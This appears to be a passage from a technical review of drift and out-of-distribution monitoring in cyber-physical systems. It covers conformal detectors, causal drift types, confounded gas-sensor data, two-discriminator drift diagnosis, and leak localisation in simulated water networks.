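*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) adapts conformal detection to camera images in a control loop. The paper simulates a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 km/h. A neural network uses the camera image to estimate the distance to the vehicle, and a learned controller uses that distance and the car's speed to apply the brakes. The training images had little or no rain, from 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 100.

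Earlier nonconformity measures had to search the stored training data or estimate densities, which is impractical for images. Cai and Koutsoukos used neural networks instead. One compresses an image and reconstructs it, and a large reconstruction error marks the image as unlike the training data. Another maps images similar to the training data close to a central point, so an image's distance from that point can serve as its nonconformity score.

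The rain rose above 20 in 92 of the 200 simulations. In one of these, the estimated distance was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car hit the vehicle ahead. Across the settings, the monitors raised at most two false alarms in the 108 normal runs and missed none of the other 92. They took 12 to 21 images on average to respond, or about 0.6 to 1 second. A car at 97 km/h travels 27 metres in a second, and the simulations stopped at the first alarm, so they do not show whether the car could still have avoided a crash.

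Consecutive images are similar, so a martingale over the whole drive would grow even in familiar conditions. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore used only the latest 5 to 20 images, or generated several reconstructions of a single image, and set the alarm threshold by experiment. The 1/c guarantee does not apply here. They also treated p-values from a fixed calibration set as independent. Kuang and Xia's formula contradicts this, but the effect is probably small with 2,040 calibration images and such short windows.

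The test also suited an input monitor because rain visibly changed the images, and so P(X), but not how the car braked. Worn brakes would have left the images much the same at first, so an input monitor would have had little to detect.

### Unfamiliar but safe

*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) argues that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal because such inputs are often harmless. The researchers trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the motion differed greatly from the training data, but the pole stayed safely upright.

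Their monitor predicts danger directly. It uses a vehicle's last five positions, speeds and headings to forecast the next five. It then calculates the safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to an obstacle minus the required distance, and raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance C for forecasting errors.

The allowance adapts during operation. Five steps later the true margin is known, so the monitor can check whether the allowance was large enough. It sets e = 1 if it was not and e = 0 if it was, and updates the share of errors that C may fail to cover:

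δ(t+1) = δ(t) + 0.005 · (0.1 − e(t)).

Each failure lowers δ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so in the long run the allowance is guaranteed to cover an average of 90 per cent of errors, however the data change. Over 200 steps, the longest run in one of the experiments, the guaranteed coverage is only 79.5 per cent. Lin and colleagues also retrain the forecasting model on cases where it made large errors.

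They tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles. One was a small car in a corridor 1.5 metres wide, whose laser distance sensor lost five of its 21 beams or became noisy. The other was a racing car that had trained with one other car on the track and was tested with up to five. In the table, recall is the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor gave a warning, and precision is the share of warnings that were correct.

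| Condition | Measure | Forecast only | With allowance | With allowance and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five beams missing | Recall | 48% | 56% | 94% |
| Five beams missing | Precision | 100% | 92% | 76% |
| Noisy beams | Recall | 79% | 96% | 98% |
| Noisy beams | Precision | 97% | 61% | 79% |
| Five other cars | Recall | 82% | 97% | 98% |
| Five other cars | Precision | 71% | 54% | 59% |

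The adaptive allowance alone hardly helped with the missing beams, and most of the improvement there came from retraining. The retraining data included runs that ended in crashes, which are harmless in a simulator but not on a road. On the racetrack, about four in ten warnings were still false.

The monitor also needs error-free data on the vehicle's state and the position of every obstacle. The faults in the corridor affected only the beams that the steering controller used, and the monitor received the true position. If the position sensor drifted, both the forecast and the later check would be wrong.

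### Signs of weakening stability

In their drone flights, van Beers and colleagues used the correlation between successive measurements of rotor speed as the warning signal. This correlation tends to rise as a system recovers more slowly from disturbances. In the simplest model, a deviation x follows x(t+1) = a · x(t) + noise. A disturbance halves in one step when a = 0.5 and in about seven steps when a = 0.9. The correlation between successive values equals a, so the measurements are enough to estimate a without a model of the drone.

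Rotor speed is useful to monitor because it reflects both the controller's commands and the drone's response. Van Beers and colleagues removed slow trends from this signal and used a moving window of 300 measurements, or 0.6 seconds. Most of the increase in the signal came from the damaged rotor, so it may also help locate damage. Damage to a rear rotor had a larger effect than damage to a front one, probably because the battery sits at the back and makes the rear rotors work harder.

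The flights do not show how well the signal would work as an alarm. The percentages reported earlier compare medians over flights of about a minute, and the team calculated them afterwards, so they give no false-alarm rate or detection delay for a 0.6-second window. In 120 further flights, a human pilot flew a similar drone with different control software. That drone could still hover with 55 per cent blade damage, far more than the first could tolerate. The correlation rose with damage on both drones, but their controllers differ, so a threshold chosen for one would probably not suit the other.

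Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Stability-Drift Early Warning for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Degradation Attacks*, compare a drone's motion with the prediction of a simple physical model f. At each step they calculate

D(t) = ‖x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t))‖,

the distance between the measured next state and the one the model predicts from the current state x and command u. They average D over a short window and raise a warning when the average exceeds its normal mean by 2.5 standard deviations. In 20 normal flights the mean was 0.016 and the standard deviation 0.006, which puts the threshold at 0.031.

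They tested the method only in simulation, with the PX4 autopilot software controlling a virtual four-rotor drone that hovered, moved slowly or flew between waypoints. In some flights they imitated an attack by adding a slowly growing bias to the inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. The warning came on average 6.8 seconds before the flight became visibly unstable, when the median position error was still below 12 centimetres. When they instead delayed the controller's updates by small, irregular amounts, the warning came 5.1 seconds before visible instability.

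There were no false alarms, even during aggressive manoeuvres. But 20 normal flights alone cannot rule out a false alarm in as many as one flight in seven. The lead of 6.8 seconds is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description elsewhere of the sensor bias, where the warning came after about 12 seconds and a clear tracking error only at around 40 seconds, a lead of about 28 seconds.

The method depends on how well f describes the drone. If the drone picked up a load, its motion would no longer match the model, and the monitor might raise an alarm even though nothing was wrong with the drone. The measure rose for both the biased sensor and the irregular timing, so the operator cannot tell from a warning which of them to look for.

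## Why an alarm does not identify the cause

On the simulated drone, a biased sensor and irregular timing led to the same warning. The heated water tank has a similar ambiguity. If k is the power lost per degree of difference between the water and the room, keeping the water at 60 °C in a 20 °C room takes 40k. When the sensor read 2 °C low, the heater kept the water at 62 °C and used 42k. Insulation that leaks 5 per cent more heat would also require 1.05k · 40 = 42k, and the temperature log would show 60 °C in either case.

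### Rival explanations for the heater power

At least two other faults fit the same records. The heater may deliver only 95.2 per cent of its power to the water, or the room thermometer may read 2 °C high, so that the room is really at 18 °C. The last two columns of the table describe a test in which someone switches the heater off and lets the tank cool completely while the room thermometer reads 20 °C.

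| Explanation | Power, room reading 20 °C | Power, room reading 10 °C | Initial cooling, heater off | Final tank reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank sensor reads 2 °C low | 42k | 52k | 5% faster than normal | 18 °C |
| Room sensor reads 2 °C high | 42k | 52k | 5% faster than normal | 18 °C |
| Insulation leaks 5% more | 42k | 52.5k | 5% faster than normal | 20 °C |
| Heater delivers less heat | 42k | 52.5k | Normal | 20 °C |

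More data from a room at 20 °C would make the estimate of 42k more precise, but it could not distinguish between these explanations, because they all predict the same power at that temperature. Measurements in a colder room would distinguish one pair of explanations from the other, because the two pairs' predictions differ by 0.5k. If each power reading has a random error with standard deviation k, the mean of 36 independent readings has a standard error of k/6, so the difference is three standard errors.

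*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) writes a health indicator as z = d + b + n, where d is true degradation, b is sensor bias and n is noise. A rule based on z cannot separate d from b without an independent reference. For example, a second thermometer in the tank would identify a faulty tank sensor, provided the two do not age in the same way.

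The cooling test separates the insulation from the heater, but it takes the tank out of service. A less disruptive test raises the set point to 65 °C in a room at 20 °C. The expected value is then 47k if the tank sensor is faulty and 47.25k if there is a leak. This gap is half the one in the cold room, so the test needs four times as many readings. *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024) recommends such tests, which engineers call active diagnosis, because a system under feedback control can produce normal-looking data despite a fault.

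*Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (2020) defines when engineers can tell one fault from another. A residual is the difference between a measurement and what a model of normal behaviour predicts. One fault is isolable from another if some residual responds to the first but not to the second. In the tank, the difference between the two water thermometers' readings responds to a fault in the first thermometer but not to a leak. To isolate the leak from the thermometer fault, an engineer needs another residual, such as the heater power minus the power expected from the second thermometer's reading.

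This definition ignores noise. In *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification*, Kong, McMahon and Lahijanian (2025) use diagnosability to measure how far apart the predictions of the true fault and its closest rival are, relative to the uncertainty. If diagnosability is zero, passive observation cannot distinguish the two. In one of their examples, a machine has two control inputs, and a fault halves the effect of the second. If the controller always sets the second input to zero, the healthy and faulty machines behave identically.

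Kong and colleagues also consider faults that are missing from the engineer's list. A calculation that compares only the listed faults may assign a high probability to a wrong one, so they add a test that can reject them all. The test works only if the missing fault produces data that the listed faults would not. Suppose the heater is faulty, but the engineer has listed only the tank sensor and the insulation. Power readings at any room temperature would fit a leak in the insulation perfectly, so the test would not reject it.

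The drift terms from earlier do not distinguish the four cases. Suppose a model predicts heater power from the tank and room readings. In all four cases, the readings are still 60 and 20 °C but the power has risen, so P(Y|X) has changed. All four therefore count as real drift, although in two of them only a thermometer has changed.

An alarm in a larger system has more possible causes. In district heating, a building that extracts heat poorly returns warmer water to the network, which changes the meter data. *A Physically Informed Changepoint Score for Fault Prioritisation in District Heating* (2026) lists other possible reasons for a change in the data, including communication problems, new occupants, control behaviour, maintenance and weather. Fault reports may arrive days or weeks after a fault begins, which makes it harder to match a report to a change in the data.

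### Five causal types of drift

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, classify drift by where it starts in a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly influences. Each variable follows a rule

X_i = f_i(direct causes of X_i, U_i),

where U_i stands for random influences from outside the graph. The table applies their five types to the tank, with heater power as the predicted quantity, and to the trenching vehicle.

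| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | The distribution of a variable with no causes in the graph | The room becomes colder |
| Endogenous | The rule for a variable inside the graph | The tank thermometer starts to read low |
| Target | The rule for the predicted quantity | The insulation leaks, so the same temperatures require more power |
| Confounder | The distribution of a variable that influences both an input and the predicted quantity | Harder ground makes the crew slow down and also causes load peaks |
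| Structural | The arrows | New software makes the heater respond to the outdoor temperature |

The thermometer fault and the leak therefore belong to different types, although both cause real drift for the power model. Barboza and colleagues match exogenous drift to virtual drift and the other four types to real drift. But exogenous drift is virtual only if the model receives the variable that changed, as in the earlier example of a cold month.

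The graph cannot contain loops, but a controlled system has feedback. An engineer can represent that feedback by treating each moment separately, so that the temperature reading at noon influences the heater at 12:01, which influences the water temperature at 12:02.

A change spreads along the arrows. The distribution of any variable X_j is

P(X_j) = Σ P(X_j | direct causes) · P(direct causes),

summed over the values of the direct causes, so X_j can change because its own rule has changed or because its causes have. When the tank uses more power, the electricity bill rises and the supply cable runs warmer. Monitors on both could raise alarms even though the meter and the cable are sound. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) therefore looks for variables whose distribution has changed even for the same values of their direct causes. The size of a shift is a poor guide,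 because a variable that inherits a large change can shift more than one with a mild fault of its own.

Barboza and colleagues prove which relations stay the same after an endogenous change. If the rule for Y has not changed, P(Y | all direct causes of Y) stays the same, but the relation between Y and an earlier cause may change. In the tank with the faulty thermometer, heater power still depends on the true water and room temperatures as it did before. An engineer could use this to rule out a leak, but the log does not contain the true water temperature.

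### Unmeasured common causes

A confounder makes two variables vary together because it influences both. Scaramuzza and Tamburri suggested that trenching crews speed up only where the ground is easy. In an invented example of this effect, half of the route is hard ground, which no sensor records. The crew drives at high speed 80 per cent of the time on easy ground and 20 per cent on hard ground. On easy ground, the chance of a load peak is 2 per cent at low speed and 4 per cent at high speed. On hard ground, it is 10 per cent at low speed and 20 per cent at high speed.

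| Situation | Peaks when driving fast | Peaks when driving slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Original route and crew | 7.2% | 8.4% |
| Hard ground makes up 90% of the route | 15.1% | 9.8% |
| Original route, but the crew ignores the ground and drives fast half of the time | 12.0% | 6.0% |

High speed doubles the risk on both kinds of ground in all three situations. It looks slightly safer in the original records because most fast driving happens on easy ground. The second row shows confounder drift. Barboza and colleagues prove that this kind of change can alter P(Y|X) while the effect of deliberately setting X stays the same for any given value of the confounder.

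In the third row, only the crew's habits have changed. If the crew had kept its old habits, new water jets that worked better at low speed and worse at high speed could have produced exactly the same figures. The crew drives fast half of the time in both cases, so one cannot tell from records of speed and peaks alone whether the crew or the vehicle has changed.

*Beyond Conditional Independence* (Rahman, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in general. If the causal graph is known and has no hidden common causes, comparing how each variable depends on its direct causes before and after the change gives a unique smallest set of changed parts. If X and Y have a hidden common cause, a change in X alone can fit the same data as a change in both X and Y.

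Sometimes a further check helps. If only the crew's choice of speed has changed, then for any speed x and outcome y,

P(x and y, before) + P(x and not y, after) ≤ 1.

Suppose the hidden conditions of each stretch of driving fix what would happen at speed x. The first term is then at most the share of stretches in which speed x would lead to y, and the second is at most the share in which it would not. These shares add up to 1, so a sum above 1 would prove that something besides the crew had changed. In the example, the crew drives at each speed half of the time both before and after, so the sum cannot exceed 1 and the check is inconclusive.

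Rahman and colleagues also prove that if a set of suspected parts explains the data, so does any larger set containing it, because a suspected part need not have changed. Their test can therefore show that a set leaves out a part that changed, but it cannot rule out a set for including unchanged parts.

### Signatures in simulated streams

Barboza and colleagues tested whether each causal type leaves a recognisable pattern. They built artificial streams from three hand-made graphs. Each stream had 20,000 samples, with a drift every 2,000. They measured the change in the inputs with the maximum mean discrepancy described earlier. To measure the change in P(Y|X), they fitted one logistic regression to the first stretch of data and another to recent data, then compared the predicted probabilities. They also recorded the accuracy of a Hoeffding tree.

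| Type of drift | Change in inputs | Change in estimated P(Y\|X) | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exogenous | Yes | Yes | Low to moderate |
| Endogenous | Yes | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Confounder | Yes | Yes | Moderate |
| Target | No | Yes | Moderate to high |
| Structural | Varies | Varies | Varies |

They conclude that each type of drift has a characteristic signature, but this is too optimistic for diagnosis. Exogenous, endogenous and confounder drift differ only in how much they reduce accuracy, and those ranges overlap. Exogenous drift also changed the estimate of P(Y|X) even though every rule in the graph stayed the same, probably because the best-fitting logistic regression, like the straight line fitted to a pump's output, depends on where the inputs lie.

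Combinations of drift types make the patterns harder to interpret. When target drift accompanied another type, the inputs changed in much the same way as under that type alone, and accuracy usually fell further. An engineer who saw both measures rise and accuracy fall sharply could suspect either endogenous drift or a combination of exogenous and target drift.

In one graph, target drift barely reduced accuracy because the inputs included effects of the predicted quantity. Such inputs are common in machinery. For example, a model may estimate bearing wear from the vibration it causes. If a new lubricant made bearings wear faster, the vibration would still indicate the wear, and the model might remain accurate. In the simulations, accuracy fell sharply when the link between the predicted quantity and one such effect disappeared.

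Barboza and colleagues acknowledge that different signatures are not enough to identify the cause from observations alone. They suggest using data from deliberate interventions, as in the cooling test.

### Gases recorded in separate periods

In a widely used gas-sensor dataset, the identity of the gas was confounded with the time of recording, which misled researchers for years. Vergara and colleagues, who also made the three-year San Diego recordings, published the dataset in 2013. It contains 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made over 16 months with 72 metal-oxide sensors in a wind tunnel. In *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations*, Nik Dennler and colleagues found from the time stamps in the file names that the experimenters had recorded the gases in separate batches, sometimes weeks apart, and had never alternated gases from one trial to the next.

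The sensors drifted over the same months, so their readings in clean air indicated the date and therefore the gas. In each trial, the sensors recorded for 20 seconds before any gas entered the tunnel. Dennler and colleagues trained a classifier on the first tenth of a second of these recordings and tested it on other trials chosen at random. It identified the gas correctly 94.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

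Subtracting each sensor's initial reading, a standard correction for drift, necessarily reduced accuracy at the start of the trial to the level of guessing. Five seconds later, still before the gas entered, accuracy was clearly higher again. The sensors also drifted within each trial, and this short-term drift differed between the batches.

Dennler and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by keeping only three gases recorded close together in time, removing the sensor type that drifted most and using a less affected set of sensors. After they subtracted the initial readings, accuracy stayed near the 33 per cent expected from guessing until the gas entered, then rose to slightly above 60 per cent. On the full dataset it had reached nearly 100 per cent. Drift may not explain the whole gap, because the chosen sensors sat to one side of the gas plume and probably received less gas.

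Eighteen publications used the data to test gas recognition without taking precautions against this problem. Their reported accuracies are probably too high, but nobody can say by how much because most of the teams did not publish their code.

More recordings on the same schedule would not have helped, just as more readings at 20 °C would not help with the tank. Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals and presenting the gases in random order. If random order is impractical, experimenters can record several batches of each gas at different times and test a classifier on batches from periods not used to train it. A plant can have the same problem. If it changes its raw material in the week when technicians replace the sensors, engineers cannot separate the two effects using the records.

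### Two statistics for the type of drift

Data can still answer a narrower question, whether P(X) or P(Y|X) has changed. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, describes a method that works as follows:

1. It pools equal numbers of old and recent samples and marks each one with its window.
2. It trains one classifier to guess the window from the inputs X, and another to guess it from X and the label Y.
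3. On samples held back from training, it calculates each classifier's average penalty, which is −ln of the probability assigned to the correct window. Guessing at random gives a penalty of ln 2, or 0.693.

The two statistics are

covariate statistic = 0.693 − penalty with X,

functional statistic = penalty with X − penalty with X and Y.

The covariate statistic measures how much the inputs reveal about the window, and the functional statistic measures how much more the label reveals once the inputs are known. If P(Y|X) has not changed, the label adds nothing, so the functional statistic is ideally zero no matter how much the inputs have shifted.

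The two statistics can distinguish the trenching vehicle's harder route from its worn nozzles, which a count of load peaks could not do. With perfect classifiers, the harder route gives 0.051 and 0, while the worn nozzles give 0 and 0.0027. The 0.0027 is small because peaks are rare and the wear matters only in dense sand. Detecting it at three standard errors takes about 820 independent labelled samples in each window, even if the analyst already knows to look at dense sand.

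A more obvious approach is to train a model on each window and test it on the other. Oda shows that this can mistake virtual drift for real drift, because each model makes errors on inputs it has never seen. In one test, P(Y|X) stayed the same while the two windows' inputs moved apart. The model-swapping score rose from 0.001 to 0.346, while the functional statistic stayed within 0.002 of zero.

The classifiers can still cause errors. If the classifier that uses only X misses a change in the inputs that the other classifier detects, the functional statistic increases and virtual drift looks like real drift. The task also gets harder with many inputs. With 1,000 samples per window, the method worked reliably with random forests for up to 64 inputs, far fewer than the trenching vehicle's 650 data tags.

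Sometimes the data are insufficient to answer even this narrower question. The two statistics together cannot exceed 0.693, so if the inputs alone almost identify the window, the functional statistic must be small. For example, if all the old data come from winter and all the new data from summer, there are no observations of the old system in summer heat. A functional statistic near zero then does not show that the system is unchanged.

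The drift monitor in Oda's *What Changed?* has three possible diagnoses. It reports real drift when the functional statistic is high, and virtual drift when only the covariate statistic is high. If the covariate statistic exceeds 90 per cent of its maximum, the monitor reports that the windows are incomparable. Engineers have to leave out inputs that always increase, such as an operating-hours counter, because these would separate any two windows even if nothing else had changed.

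### WATCH

The WATCH system of Prinster and colleagues uses two conformal martingales (the betting method described in the previous section) to distinguish types of drift. The first uses the model's prediction errors, so it needs labels. The second measures how far each new input lies from earlier ones and needs no labels.

When the input martingale detects a change, WATCH starts to adapt the error martingale. It gives each calibration sample a weight of approximately

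w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x),

so samples that resemble the new inputs count more. If the inputs have merely shifted towards familiar but formerly rare values, the weighted errors look normal and the error martingale stays low.

| Input martingale | Error martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Detects a change | No alarm | Mild virtual drift, to which WATCH has adapted |
| Detects a change | Alarm | Virtual drift too severe for adaptation |
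| No change | Alarm | Real drift |

Prinster and colleagues tested these rules on medical-expenditure data, with 200 random repetitions for each kind of shift, and the average results matched the table. With real drift, the error martingale raised the alarm after about 116 samples on average, compared with 537 for an older method that tracks a model's error rate under a similar guarantee.

The second row is ambiguous because real and virtual drift can occur together. For example, if the ageing sensor described earlier develops an offset for worn machines, both P(X) and P(Y|X) change. For this same fault, WATCH reports severe virtual drift if both martingales respond, whereas Oda's monitor reports real drift if its functional statistic is high enough.

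The general theorem behind the WATCH paper's guarantee on false alarms assumes that the next sample may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Early versions of the paper left out this assumption. Prinster and colleagues later added it and gave a counterexample with three observations to show why it is necessary. The correction does not affect their experiments, but the assumption rarely holds for raw plant data. For example, a tank's next temperature depends mainly on its latest one.

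### Error rates and responses

Oda compared the two-statistic monitor with older detectors on artificial streams of 20,000 samples. Two kinds of stream contained real drift halfway through, one contained virtual drift and one contained no drift. In the table, "SEA" is a stream in which a decision threshold moves. All the detectors ran with their default settings, and the WATCH results come from Oda's reimplementation.

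| Detector | False alarms | Missed drifts | Correct type | Delay in samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | 18% | 60% on SEA | 50% | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| Page-Hinkley | 13% | 5% | 50% | 90–690 |
| D3 | 0% | 100% of real drifts | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH | 20% | 60% on SEA | 100% | 34–5,506 |
| Two statistics | 0% | 0% | 100% | 500–1,650 |

The 50 per cent scores for drift type reflect the scoring method. ADWIN, DDM and Page-Hinkley do not identify the type of drift, so Oda counted each of their alarms as a diagnosis of real drift, and each D3 alarm as a diagnosis of virtual drift. WATCH is a fairer comparison, and it was much faster when the drift was strong. It detected a sudden change of rule after 34 to 51 samples, while the two-statistic monitor needed at least 500 to detect any drift.

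The perfect scores come from only 40 runs, so a false-alarm rate of up to about 9 per cent could have gone unnoticed. The streams also contained only clear cases. In a separate test with the functional statistic close to its threshold, repeated checks led to a decision in 63 per cent of runs, and the decisions split almost evenly between the two possible actions. Oda describes these decisions as confident coin flips. A more cautious version based on betting deferred such cases but took longer to detect clear ones.

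Oda also tested whether knowing the type of drift improves the response. One policy retrained the model after every alarm, using 2,000 labels each time. Another retrained it only after a diagnosis of real drift.

| Policy | Accuracy, moved threshold | Accuracy, changed rule | Accuracy, virtual drift | Labels used for virtual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrain | 0.867 | 0.604 | 0.894 | 0 |
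| Always retrain | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.896 | 2,000 |
| Retrain after real drift only | 0.917 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0 |

Retraining after virtual drift used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy by 0.002. If each label required a technician to open a machine, diagnosing the drift as virtual would save a lot of work. But the result depends on the model. The one in this test remained suitable for the new inputs, whereas a straight line fitted to a curved relation might not. The saving also depends on labels arriving promptly.

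### The type of drift and the part that failed

Knowing the type of drift is not enough to identify the part that failed. The INSECTS recordings are a good example because the cause of their drift is known. At each of five abrupt temperature changes, Oda's monitor reported changes in both the inputs and their relation to the species. It also recognised which periods resembled each other, without using temperature data. But its output did not indicate that temperature was the cause, and an ageing light detector could also have changed both statistics.

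*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes a similar problem in data pipelines, where a change in the population and a fault in the software that prepares the data can affect the same model inputs. Methods that divide a loss of accuracy between changes in P(X) and changes in P(Y|X) do not explicitly distinguish population changes from software faults.

In the heated tank, a monitor of the power model would report real drift whether the thermometer was faulty or the insulation was leaking, and Oda's policy prescribes retraining for real drift. If the insulation is leaking, retraining makes the predictions correct for as long as the leak remains. If the thermometer is faulty, retraining also makes the predictions correct, but the water stays at 62 °C. When a technician replaces the thermometer, the water returns to 60 °C and the power to 40k, but the retrained model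 still predicts 42k.

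## Tracing drift to a sensor, a place or a mechanism

A technician who has to repair the tank needs to know which part to inspect. In a plant with hundreds of sensors, even a short list of suspect parts would save a lot of work. Several methods produce such a list from recorded data, though some also need a diagram of how the parts influence each other.

### Explaining a classifier that dates the samples

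Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift*, find out what has changed with the help of a classifier that guesses when each sample was recorded. Their method works as follows:

1. A drift detector estimates when the change happened.
2. As in the D3 detector, a classifier learns to tell samples from before that time from later ones.
3. An explanation method measures how much the classifier relies on each sensor.

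D3 uses its classifier only to decide whether to raise an alarm. Here the drift is already known, and the aim is to find which readings distinguish earlier data from later data.

Permutation importance, a common explanation method, shuffles one sensor's readings among the samples and measures how much the classifier's accuracy falls. Suppose a classifier dates 90 per cent of samples correctly. If shuffling sensor 7's readings reduces this to 60 per cent, and shuffling sensor 3's reduces it to 89 per cent, sensor 7 has an importance of 30 points and sensor 3 an importance of 1.

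A sensor can score low even if its readings have changed. If two neighbouring sensors record the same change equally clearly, the classifier needs only one of them, so both may score low. Hinder and colleagues point out that one drifting variable is enough to detect drift, but a good explanation should cover every variable that drifts.

Importance scores also don't show the direction of a change. A counterfactual explanation does, by altering a sample as little as possible until the classifier assigns it to the other period. It might show that a June sample would be classified as a January one if the pressure were 0.3 bar higher. According to the second part of the 2024 survey by Hinder and colleagues, the method works well only for abrupt drift and takes a lot of computing.

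The same classifier can also identify which samples the drift affects. Many papers call this drift localisation. If a pump's data had changed only at high speed, for example, the affected samples would all come from periods of high speed. The survey tested three ways of finding such samples, using points spread evenly over a square that shifted diagonally. A method based on random forests, which combine many decision trees, did best, and the other two were seldom much better than chance.

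Even the random forests did much worse after the researchers rotated the data so that the drift lay in combinations of variables. A decision tree splits the data on one variable at a time and needs many splits to follow a slanted boundary. Most older methods compare small regions of the data, which tends to fail on images, so *Drift Localization using Conformal Predictions* applies conformal prediction to a classifier's output instead.

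### Leaks and faulty sensors in simulated networks

In *Localizing Anomalies in Critical Infrastructure using Model-Based Drift Explanations*, Vaquet, Hinder and colleagues (2024) tested the approach on L-Town, a simulated water network modelled on part of Limassol in Cyprus. The area they used has 661 junctions, 764 pipes and 29 pressure sensors. They simulated leaks 7 to 19 millimetres wide in every pipe. Each simulation covered a month, with a reading every 15 minutes. The leak started at a random time and lasted until the end.

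A leak lowers the pressure in more than one place, so the method can find it only if the effect fades with distance. Vaquet and colleagues treat a leak of size a as additional demand at one junction. They assume that if two sets of pressures differ while demand is the same, the total difference shrinks to at most a fraction C of its size in each time step. If no junction has more than D neighbours and q = C(D + 1) is less than 1, the effect of the leak at a junction d pipes away is less than

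K · a^α · q^d / (1 − q),

where K and α describe how strongly a change in demand affects the pressure. With q = 0.5, this limit halves with every pipe, and after five pipes it is about 3 per cent of its value at the leak. But it is only an upper limit, so the nearest sensor need not show the largest change.

The table compares several ways of choosing the sensor that changed most. The simplest picks the one with the largest change in average reading. The tree-based methods are random forests and extra trees, a variant that chooses its splits more randomly. The last two columns cover separate tests with faulty sensors, in which a method that always identifies the faulty sensor has an F1 score of 1.

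| Method | Average distance from leak, in steps | Other sensors closer to the leak | Nearest three sensors found | F1, water | F1, power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.8 | 14.0 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Largest change in average | 7.7 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | 8.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Logistic regression | 9.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Random forest, permutation importance | 5.1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
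| Extra trees, built-in importance | 5.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

The median distance was 27 steps for random choice and 5 for every other method. Each of these other methods chose the sensor nearest to the leak in at least half of the cases, so the remaining distance comes from the spacing of the sensors. A repair crew would still have to search the surrounding pipes. The tree-based methods did better in the harder cases, where simpler methods sometimes chose a sensor far away.

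The random forest with permutation importance was best at finding the sensor nearest the leak but worse than the simple tests at finding the nearest three. This could be because the neighbouring sensors add little information once the classifier has the reading closest to the leak, so they score low even though their pressure readings have changed. An engineer who wants to use several sensors to narrow down the location might therefore do better with separate tests on each one.

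Tree-based methods almost always identified a faulty sensor in the water network, with F1 scores from 0.96 to 0.99. In a simulated power grid with 58 nodes, their scores were only 0.62 to 0.66, even though the grid had just five measuring points. A random guess there was right one time in five, compared with about one in 27 for the water network. Vaquet and colleagues attribute the lower scores to noise, because each grid node is a single household, while each water node combines the demand of several, which smooths it.

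Logistic regression did badly on sensor faults in both networks. Its decision boundary is flat, so it cannot recognise, for example, a sensor whose noise has increased but whose average has stayed the same.

Vaquet and colleagues gave every method the time of the change, so these scores do not include errors in dating it. If a leak starts on day 10 of a month but a detector puts it on day 15, a third of the samples marked "before" come from the leaking network, and the difference between the "before" and "after" averages shrinks by a third. A slowly ageing sensor has no single time of change. Small leaks near the network's inlet were also hard to find because the strong inflow hid them. The researchers could not explain poor results in some other areas.

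*A Multivariate Statistical Framework for Detection, Classification and Pre-localization of Anomalies* (2025) tested how uncertain demand affects the search for leaks by adding random noise to the demand at each junction. More noise made the estimated location less accurate. Larger leaks were easier to find, and several simultaneous leaks were harder to separate. Some of the error may arise because two places that are close on a map can be far apart along the pipes.

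### Time as a node in a causal graph

A before-and-after classifier does not separate the cause of a change from its effects. If demand rises, water flows faster through a pump and the pump's motor runs hotter. The classifier might then rank motor temperature first, even though the motor is working properly.

Komnick and colleagues address this by adding the date T to the causal graph as a variable. If only demand has changed, the date adds no information about motor temperature once the flow is known, so the graph has an arrow from T to flow but none from T to temperature. If the motor's bearing has worn, the same flow produces a higher temperature than before, so the graph has an arrow from T to temperature. The variables to correct are the direct children of T, meaning those that an arrow from T points to.

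They learn the graph with the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if its two variables are independent, either on their own or once some other variables are known. It then works out the direction of as many of the remaining links as it can.

Komnick and colleagues prove that if the graph is correct and has no loops, the direct children of T are the smallest set of variables whose rules would have to change to restore the earlier distribution. In their example, a timer turns a sprinkler off in the evening, and rain also turns it off. Changing the sprinkler's rule is enough to make the evening like the afternoon, but the new rule must still keep the sprinkler off in the rain, because it never ran in the rain in the afternoon.

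They tested the method on artificial data with one abrupt drift in each stream. To create the data, they fitted probability models to US census records and Portuguese school records, then changed some of the models' rules.

| Change | Variables that drifted | Runs in which the method linked all of them to T |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | Capital gains, capital losses, income | 8 of 10 |
| More women in technical jobs | Occupation | 9 of 10 |
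| Support programme for girls | School support | 10 of 10 |

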